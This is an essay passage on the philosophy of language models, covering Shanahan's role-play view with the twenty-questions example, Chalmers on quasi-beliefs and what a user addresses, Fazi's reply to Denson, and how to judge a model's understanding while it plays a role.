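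Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, proposed with two colleagues in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. He illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A model may say it has thought of an object when it hasn't settled on one. At the end it names an object that fits all its answers, but if we regenerate that last answer, it may name a different object that fits equally well. So the model had no particular object in mind, though the conversation read as if it did. A model that first writes the object down in notes the user can't see would play the game as a person does.

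In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers asks what the user is addressing. The network is a poor candidate because it may be running thousands of conversations at once and producing different opinions in each. The computer is also a poor candidate because successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. He prefers something closer to the running conversation itself, which includes a record of its earlier replies. Because people disagree about whether such a thing has real beliefs, he says that it has *quasi-beliefs*, meaning that we can interpret its behaviour as if it believed things. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, her reply to Denson, Fazi says that a model has the unity of a structure, not of a self. If so, a network may have a good deal of order without being anyone who could mean something.

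Role play makes it hard to say what a model believes, as it did with GPT-4.5's young persona, but what the model understands is easier to judge. An actor who plays a mathematician can recite a proof without following it, but if he solves new problems that the audience calls out, he understands mathematics himself. A model that plays a patient teacher and explains the minus signs to suit this particular pupil is doing something more like solving the new problems than reciting the proof. A model's mistakes in a role are harder to interpret, because a model playing a medieval doctor should recommend bleeding the patient, and that doesn't show whether it could give better advice outside the role.
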